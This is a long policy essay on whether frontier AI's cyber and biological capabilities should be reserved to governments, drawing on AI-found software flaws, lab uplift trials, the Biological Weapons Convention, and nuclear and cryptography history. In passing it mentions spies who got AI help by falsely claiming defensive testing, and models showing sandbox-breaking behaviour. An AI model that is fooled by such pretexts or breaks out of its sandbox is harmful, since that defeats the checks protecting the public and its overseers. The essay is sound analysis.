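If only government agencies had been allowed to use models this good in August 2026, Calif and Wiz would probably not have found the attack, at least not then, and PHP's developers would have gone on treating the memory problem as theoretical. There would have been no leak and no week of shutdowns, a real benefit that would have lasted until somebody hostile found the same attack.

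An American monopoly on such AI might not have stopped others from finding the PHP flaws for long. The Lupa.cz article cites a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that three teams found them independently within about five weeks. Foreign intelligence services are not bound by an American monopoly, and models that anyone can download are months behind the best ones. An attacker who found the flaws first could have used them before there was any patch or warning. Woodward and Rogoyski take some comfort that AI-run attacks have so far used familiar weaknesses, such as neglected updates and default passwords. The PHP flaws make that less reassuring, because even a perfectly maintained server was vulnerable to them until 21 October.

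The agencies might also have found the attack themselves. They would then have had to choose between reporting it and keeping a way into a large share of the world's websites, including those of every government they spy on. If they had reported it, PHP's small team would still have written the same patch and warned the same hosting companies. But fewer people would have known about the attack, and Calif could not have posted its video, so a leak would have been somewhat less likely.

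A state monopoly would have helped most after the patch came out, because criminals would have had to turn it into a working attack without the best models. That is a reason to keep the strongest models from unvetted users during those days. But website owners need help at the same time to find forgotten copies of PHP and repair versions the developers no longer support, so a rule that shut out both groups would slow repairs as well as attacks.

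### Who may attack now

The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorization. A company whose files have been stolen may not break into the thief's server to get them back. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) says that Congress has let defence contractors support certain government operations but has never given private firms a general right to "hack back". Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar effect. This leaves lawful attacks to the military, intelligence agencies, police and their contractors.

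Those agencies already use private models. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to customize it. According to TechSpot's summary, it is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations or whether Mythos has been used in any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

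The arrangement is strange because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that the ban exempted supply to the NSA. If the report is right, the state can get a first-rate offensive capability without owning the company or even being on good terms with it. The state also depends on the company's staff to adapt the tool, which a government planning for war may not like.

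The US government has moved towards letting more private firms carry out cyberattacks. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 called for incentives to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. Some members of Congress wanted to revive letters of marque, the licences under which private ships once captured enemy vessels for a share of the prize. *Modern-day privateers* (Combs, 2026) describes a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 to let the president license companies to pursue foreign scam gangs. Senator Mike Lee's version, from July 2026, would let hackers keep a percentage of what they seize. It went to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. By September it was "going nowhere", according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026).

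President Trump's memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Companies can propose targets, but officials at the Justice and Homeland Security departments must review each operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that strays into an American system must stop and report it.

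This is very different from privateering because the state keeps the decision and the company only supplies skill, which partly answers Dorfman and Harel's worry about contractors who act on their own judgement. Two parts of the programme look weaker. Officials are to assume that a gang has no tie to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows one, so a contractor could attack a state's proxies by mistake. The legal basis is also untested. Hardy points out that the programme rests on an exception for law enforcement, and that no court has ruled on whether the exception covers a company acting for the government. Participants also get no protection from civil lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*, and Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* raises the possibility that foreign countries will prosecute them.

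### Is the state a safer holder?

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. How it got them has never been publicly established. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and former officials later told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft learned of the flaw after the theft and issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

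On 12 May 2017, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. The CIA also lost a large collection of its hacking tools. An employee took the collection in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing material from it in March 2017. A court later convicted the employee.

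Supporters of state custody can fairly say that the patch had been out for two months when WannaCry struck, so its victims share the blame. They can add that a few small programs are easier to smuggle out than a frontier model's enormous file. But the theft of a model would be worse in one way, because installing a single patch protected a machine from EternalBlue, whereas a stolen model could keep finding new flaws for as long as it remained better than the defenders' own tools.

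The Shadow Brokers case shows that a capability is not necessarily secure once an intelligence agency has it, since the NSA was about as experienced a guardian as any government could have offered. Government networks also need outside help, as others do. Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems in a test reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. None of this proves that companies are safer, and no AI company has yet had to withstand the sort of sustained attack that the NSA faces daily.

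EternalBlue raises a second problem, which would exist even if no tool ever leaked. An agency that spies through software flaws has a reason to leave them open. The United States handles this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from the intelligence, military, law enforcement and economic departments. The board decides whether to tell the maker by weighing the flaw's value for spying against how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. The NSA itself runs the secretariat, and flaws covered by confidentiality agreements can escape review.

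The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. For fiscal year 2023, intelligence officials reported 39 disclosures through the process, while Mythos's users found 10,000 serious flaws in a couple of months. The two counts cover different things, but a committee that debates flaws one by one could not handle the output of a model like Mythos. If the state were the only one finding flaws, it would need to report nearly all of them quickly and by default.

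AI also weakens the main argument for keeping flaws secret, which is that nobody else is likely to find them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 secret flaws by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, and that a flaw and its exploit survive for almost seven years on average. On those figures, an agency could often keep a flaw with little risk to its own citizens. But several teams found the PHP flaws within weeks of one another, after the flaws had been in the code since at least 2012. One case doesn't outweigh a large sample, and the teams may have looked in the same place because they used similar models. Still, if rediscovery is becoming this common, the NSA's rivals may well find a flaw within weeks of the agency deciding to keep it secret.

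A government could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the models to a civilian agency with no spying mission. The agency's own staff would still have to examine the world's software, including obscure programs that matter only to one hospital or port. Foreign companies would have to trust an American office to tell them about security flaws in their systems. They have had some reason for doubt since June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to cut off customers everywhere from its two most advanced models.

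### What the state could reserve

The state can reserve for itself operations against other people's systems without their consent, with almost no harm to defenders. Companies do not need to break into foreign networks to protect their own, and the whole country bears the risks of retaliation and mistaken identity. The August memorandum follows this principle as long as officials actually examine each operation. The state can also reserve versions of a model that engineers have adapted for espionage. The NSA's customized Mythos, if it exists in the form reported, could be kept in a government building under government guard without making hospitals worse off.

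The ability to take over a whole network, which the AI Security Institute measured, is harder to classify. It is closer to an attack than finding a flaw is, but security firms do it every day at their clients' request to show how far an intruder would get. The difference is consent, which a model cannot easily check. The spies who told Claude that they were doing defensive testing exploited this. A developer or an agency could reasonably require proof of permission before letting anyone use a model this way.

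The state cannot reserve the work of finding and repairing software flaws for itself without causing harm. The work is too large for any one agency, and the people who have to do it are scattered across software companies, hosting firms and volunteer projects around the world. Vetting users is a milder restriction, but approving only large companies and government contractors could also exclude people who need to do this work. For example, the software that mattered most in October 2026 came from a foundation with one full-time employee.

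## Should AI that can help make biological weapons be reserved to the state?

A PHP exploit does its damage as soon as someone sends it to a vulnerable server, but anyone who wants a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow an organism and find a way to spread it. AI can help with only parts of that work, and its help is harder to measure than it is for cyberattacks. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and count the steps it completes, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a dangerous pathogen, so researchers test pieces of the work on harmless substitutes. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself.

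### Advisers and design tools

General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT work mainly in language. They can explain a published method, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed, so people mostly fear that they will bring amateurs closer to the abilities of a trained virologist. Biological design tools are models trained on DNA, proteins and other biological data to produce new genetic or protein sequences. They would be of little use to an amateur, who would still have to choose what to design and then make and test it. With these tools, people fear that an expert team could make something worse than anything found in nature.

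Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute said two such tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had helped compose complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk of biological attack. He thinks this could change as models built for biology improve.

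A government would need different rules for frontier models and biological design tools. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and millions of people use it for purposes unrelated to biology, so it makes sense to leave the model with its developer and restrict its biological uses. Design tools can be much smaller. A fairly lightweight model with extra training on detailed genetic data can design bacterial viruses or toxins, according to Hindustan Times, and many university laboratories could build one. Restricting design tools would affect hardly anyone outside biology, but officials would have to supervise many laboratories instead of a few companies.

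Agents may make this distinction less clear. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. An older OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a robot followed to join pieces of DNA in a real laboratory. If an agent can run specialised software and equipment for an amateur, the amateur may no longer need to understand them.

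### Amateurs in a real laboratory

The best evidence on amateurs comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which supplies to choose.

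Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, which 69% of them managed, compared with 55% of the other group. They also generally got further before they stopped. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So these models probably did not transform what amateurs could do, but the data fit anything from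 a slight drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

Whether the 2025 result applies to late-2026 models depends partly on why participants failed, because better models can correct bad advice but would not help much with poor manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Newer models got more of it right, so the 2025 result is probably no longer a good guide to how much models can help. But this does not show that a current model would enable most amateurs to finish the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case, and there seems to be no published trial of similar size on late-2026 models.

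The need for hands-on skill may also protect the public less than many people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from long laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. They work at SecureBio, an organization focused on such risks, which may influence their view, but the surprisingly high success rate in growing cells gives their argument some support.

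AI helps much more with work on a screen than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier trials, shows the same difference in Anthropic's own work. A laboratory test with eight people found no evidence that AI helped, while people who wrote hypothetical weapons plans scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

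A newer trial, from November 2026, again tested only planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with a Chinese competitor, Kimi K3, as an aid to novices who had five hours to write a plan. The result was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison measures how much danger a new release adds to what is already on the market. If every developer uses it, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing.

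### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Treating the lower threshold as reached is partly a precaution, because Anthropic finds it difficult to be fully confident whether a model has passed it.

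It has become harder to rule out that a model has crossed the higher threshold. In June, Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, was still below the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes evidence that graders estimated the test teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas.

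Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, and doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision relied on tests with human participants. Such tests are slow and hard for others to repeat. At present, the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold, designs the test and interprets the results.

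That is a good reason to give a public body a say over release. Government testers may also have classified knowledge of real weapons programmes that a company's biologists lack. They need access to a version of the model without safeguards, probably for a few weeks, but the developer could give them that and still keep the model.

### Why biology may be harder to defend against

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable cyber or biological risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares the regulation he has in mind to that of aircraft, but adds that more aggressive measures might be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material, for example by posing severe biological risks. He writes that biological risk may be much harder to manage than cyber risk because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a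 catastrophe could be much worse.

He explains this in only one sentence, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its *Advanced AI Framework* the same month that a released pathogen copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more. Software defenders can write one patch and copy it everywhere. The hosting company Webglobe patched its supported PHP servers in about three hours. Moderna had a design for a covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorized any covid vaccine until December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to vaccinate people one at a time.

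Defenders do have some advantages before a biological attack, though. Making a pathogen requires a laboratory and supplies, which suppliers can refuse to sell, while breaking into computers requires little more than a computer. Defenders therefore have more chances to stop a biological attack early than a cyberattack, but fewer chances to limit the damage later.

Amodei's contrast supports tighter limits on AI help with biology than with software repair. A hospital may urgently need an AI model to fix a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, but very few people urgently need help with a dangerous virus to protect anyone. The contrast does not show that a government should own the model, and Amodei does not claim it does.

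### A weapon that states may not have either

The state can reserve offensive cyber operations for itself because it may lawfully carry them out, but it has no such right with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans them and binds almost every country.

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each member promises never "in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include protecting people against disease. The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. What is allowed depends largely on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not keep far more than the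 tests require.

The diplomats who drafted the article had no reason to think about software. A general-purpose model whose abilities include virology is not a biological agent or a delivery system, so the article almost certainly does not ban it. A military agency that trained a model to design pathogens for use in war would probably violate the ban on developing weapons, though the article does not mention research, and lawyers disagree about where research ends and development begins.

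For defence, testing and peaceful research, a state may lawfully hold AI that can help make biological weapons. But nobody may have the right to offensive use, one of the six rights of control. This also weakens the comparison between AI models and weapons such as tanks and missiles, which governments keep so they can use them.

Article IV covers everyone else, requiring each member to take any measures necessary "to prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. In 1990 the United States made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons. A government that let a company sell step-by-step help with such a weapon would arguably be neglecting its duty under Article IV. But the article lets each country choose its measures, so a licensing system could satisfy it as well as state custody could.

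The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Later that year, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. Officials considered the work defensive, but some experts thought it broke the treaty. A secret government laboratory with the world's best pathogen-design model would invite the same suspicion, and a rival state that could not inspect it might decide to build its own.

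### Sverdlovsk and Fort Detrick

The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization set up in the early 1970s that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

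The Soviet state had complete control at Sverdlovsk, with no company cutting corners for profit, and this control let it break the treaty and hide the deaths. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, whereas the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. But the protection in a democracy comes from courts, legislators and journalists, who may know little about a classified AI laboratory.

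Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence agencies' assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological or chemical programmes. In September the company said it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons (Último Segundo, *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA*, 2026). Some of the requests appeared to come from foreign state laboratories, according to enikos.gr. If so, a private company was refusing to help governments. An American agency with custody of the model would presumably refuse foreign governments too, but no outside supplier could refuse a request from an American government laboratory.

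State custody is aimed mainly at lone attackers and small groups. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

A lone attacker may be a government employee. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators traced the spores to a flask at an Army biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, the vaccine researcher responsible for the flask, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific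 evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from, so some doubt remains.

If the investigators were right, the anthrax attacker was a government employee with security approval and a good reason to handle the bacteria, so excluding the public from his laboratory did not stop him. An AI model is easier to supervise than a flask of anthrax in one respect, because its operator can record every question and require a second person to approve the risky ones. A company can do this as well as a government agency can, but either would have to let outsiders check the records.

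### Licences, screening and data

The smallpox virus is the closest thing in biology to a state monopoly. After health workers eradicated the disease, countries destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the 1980s only two government laboratories, one American and one Russian, have had permission to keep the virus. The arrangement has apparently worked, although in 2014 staff found forgotten vials in a government storeroom near Washington. But hardly anyone else needs the smallpox virus, and governments have found other arrangements for pathogens that many researchers use.

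In the United States, universities, companies and public laboratories may keep "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on an official list, if they register with the government, meet security rules and admit inspectors. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Congress tightened the system in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The state approves the users, while private laboratories often keep custody of the agents. This would be a natural model for access to an AI system with its biology safeguards removed. A list works less well for new organisms, because the government can't list a pathogen before someone has designed it. Anthropic's June framework would extend enforceable safety rules to privately funded research.

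Companies that make DNA to order can provide another checkpoint by comparing each order with known hazards and verifying the customer's identity. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a report in Science that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise from biosecurity experts". Anthropic wants such checks to be compulsory and to cover the makers of machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. Screening has an advantage over controlling any particular model because it applies whether the buyer got help from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

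Design tools can undermine the screening, though. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues showed that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software DNA companies used. An update caught most but not all of them. The team kept sensitive details out of the paper and let researchers apply for them, a small example of managed access.

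Governments could also restrict the data used to train design tools. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but they published the weights, so a skilled user could try to train the model further on the missing data. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 proposal in Science, would keep most biological data open and place the riskiest new data, such as results that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, under tiered controls. State custody seems more practical for such data than for whole models because the data sets are narrow, public money often pays for the experiments that produce them, and few people outside pathogen research would miss the data.

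Britain is trying a partnership between government and AI companies. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to use AI to speed up the search for medicines and vaccines, and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Hindustan Times reports £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its models. Public scientists would work closely with the models while the companies kept ownership, but the lab may find it awkward to criticise companies that supply most of its money.

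### What vaccine and drug research would lose

Anthropic's own restrictions give some idea of what legitimate users lose when access is limited. When the company launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. By August 2026 it was sending about 85% fewer, mostly because it let Fable answer more health and educational questions. Anthropic still considered Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development, because the company still blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported another 40% drop in biology blocks with Fable 5.2, but most research tasks were still blocked.

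The blocks stop so much useful work because it resembles weapons work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. A filter that checks only a question about growing a virus or isolating a toxin cannot easily identify what the answer is for.

Biomedical organizations can apply to avoid the blocks by using Mythos, the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A state that took over the model could run a similar scheme, perhaps with better background checks. But a security agency has more to fear from approving one dangerous applicant than from delaying many legitimate ones. Foreign scientists and small companies would probably wait longest for approval.

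That leaves little for the state to reserve. Some help, such as advice on spreading a pathogen through a crowd, has almost no medical use, and a model should refuse to give it to anyone except the people who test its refusals. Most other help is useful for medicine, so the state would have to share it with private laboratories. Moderna and BioNTech, which designed two of the most widely used covid vaccines, are private companies, and BioNTech is German. If only the US government held the best design tools when the next pandemic began, it would need to give companies like these access within days, so it would have to vet their scientists beforehand.

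## What happened when states kept nuclear materials and cryptography to themselves?

The United States has twice tried to keep a dual-use technology in government hands. It succeeded with nuclear weapons, which no private party may own, although companies have owned reactors since the 1950s and their fuel since the 1960s. Its controls on cryptography, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, lasted for decades but mostly collapsed at the end of the 1990s. An AI model's weights are a computer file, like an encryption program, although advocates of state control over AI tend to cite the nuclear case.

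### From physicists' secrecy to state ownership

Scientists restricted nuclear knowledge before any government did. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to hold back results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, recounts that the attempt failed at first and that an admiral told the scientists in 1940 to censor themselves if they liked, because the government would do nothing. By that June a committee of scientists was vetting papers before journals printed them. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements of graphite were wrong, gave up on it and never got enough of the alternative, heavy water.

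The voluntary system did not fully conceal nuclear research. Berkeley scientists published a discovery that hinted at plutonium, and the British embassy protested. A Soviet physicist noticed how little American journals were printing about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the work had become secret.

Congress gave the secrecy a legal basis in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which moved nuclear work from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and had to compensate the previous owners. Only the commission could lawfully own plants able to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, and nobody could make or own an atomic weapon without its permission. Smaller research facilities could stay private, and the commission was supposed to distribute material widely for research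 and medicine, in amounts too small for a weapon.

The act controlled knowledge just as strictly. It created the category "restricted data", which covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing their material or using that material to generate power, unless the commission judged publication safe. People call such information "born classified", because an idea belonged to the category from the moment someone had it, even in a private laboratory. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors had to report discoveries useful for making bomb material and could no longer patent them.

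The state owned the plants but mostly hired companies and universities to run them, under contracts that required frequent inspections and banned subcontracting without permission. The University of California, for example, managed Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first bombs. The state kept custody of what the contractors produced and decided on its use. Even inside the government, custody was separate from the right to decide on use. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the armed forces came to hold most of the arsenal but could not use a weapon without the president's authority.

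### How the nuclear line moved

Congress relaxed the rules on knowledge and reactors first and the rules on fuel later, but never relaxed those on weapons. *Public Law 235*, passed in October 1951, allowed the commission to share some restricted data with other countries. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licences lasting up to 40 years. The government still owned the fuel and supplied it on terms meant to prevent any user from building a weapon. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the commission could take the fuel back or order a plant to keep running, but it had to pay for any damage. By 1955 the commission had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology.

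In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that ended compulsory state ownership of nuclear fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Money was also a factor, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) estimated in its annual report that the change would save the government from tying up three or four billion dollars in reactor fuel by 1980. Operators of power reactors would have to own their fuel after June 1973. They still needed licences, and the commission kept the enrichment plants, where it would enrich companies' uranium for a fee.

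Electricity companies and reactor builders benefited from this, with public help. As late as 1964, every American power reactor officially counted as a research project, because the commission had not yet found any type commercially practical. The coal industry and the mineworkers' union petitioned it to find that some were, presumably because that would have ended direct federal aid to new reactors of those types.

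The US government's nuclear monopoly harmed an ally and the public. Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, lost access to American results and had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. In December 1949 the US government released radioactive iodine from its plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, in a secret experiment, and people living downwind did not find out until 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to promote the industry it regulated, a conflict that was one reason Congress broke it up in 1974.

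### Why the nuclear line held

Secrecy doesn't explain it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only three years after the act, helped by designs that spies had passed on during the war. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb, and within three years they had a design that experts considered workable.

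But the physicists had no way to get the material. In 1964 the commission had 14 reactors for making plutonium, and its three enrichment plants used 5,250 megawatts of electricity, about as much as five large modern reactors generate. A private group could not build anything like that unnoticed. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material and check the weight against the records, so an owner has trouble hiding a loss.

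Hardly anyone outside the armed forces wanted the weapon itself, either; electricity companies wanted heat. The commission looked for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, including digging a canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific, but no industry developed from them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, so the government could let companies have the fuel without giving them a weapon.

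That separation has never been perfect, because reactors also produce plutonium. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. American controls have kept these weapons out of private hands, a more modest achievement than keeping them from rival states.

### Cryptography as a munition

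After the Second World War, the US government needed no special law to dominate cryptography, because armies and diplomats were almost the only customers. The State Department classed encryption equipment as a munition, so exporters needed a separate licence for each product and named buyer. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key can open it. Two strangers can therefore communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret, which online shopping would later require.

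The NSA tried to stop academic cryptography research from spreading. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the government wanted the same "born classified" power over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Physicists had accepted a similar arrangement in 1940, when they feared Hitler.

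Diffie testified against the government's policy in the 1990s and his side won, but his history's account of how the export rules worked is convincing. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Engineers had to build security into a product from the start, and a separate version for Americans was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the weaker, exportable version to everyone, which let the government limit encryption at home without asking Congress for a law.

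### Key lengths, Clipper and the courts

Officials first tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit keys in a month or so. The government's own civilian standard used 56 bits, which made it about 65,000 times harder to break. Customers soon wanted 128 bits, which cost them almost nothing extra. Encryption weak enough for the NSA to approve was too weak for a bank because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a system that can protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

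In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephone users strong encryption while the government kept a copy of the keys. As Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) explain in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, the government would have split each chip's key in two and given one half to the Commerce Department's standards institute and the other to the Treasury. Police with legal authority could have obtained both halves and listened to calls. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials planned to buy so many that it would become the norm.

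The Clipper chip was supposed to divide control of encryption between citizens and the state, but it failed both politically and technically. Only two of 320 public comments were favourable, and in a March 1994 poll 80% of Americans opposed it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could disable the part of the system that let the police in and still use the strong encryption.

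Meanwhile encryption was spreading as free software. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, an email program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and people abroad were soon using it. Prosecutors investigated him but dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. Daniel Bernstein, who had developed an encryption method as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his code online. He won in two federal courts, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

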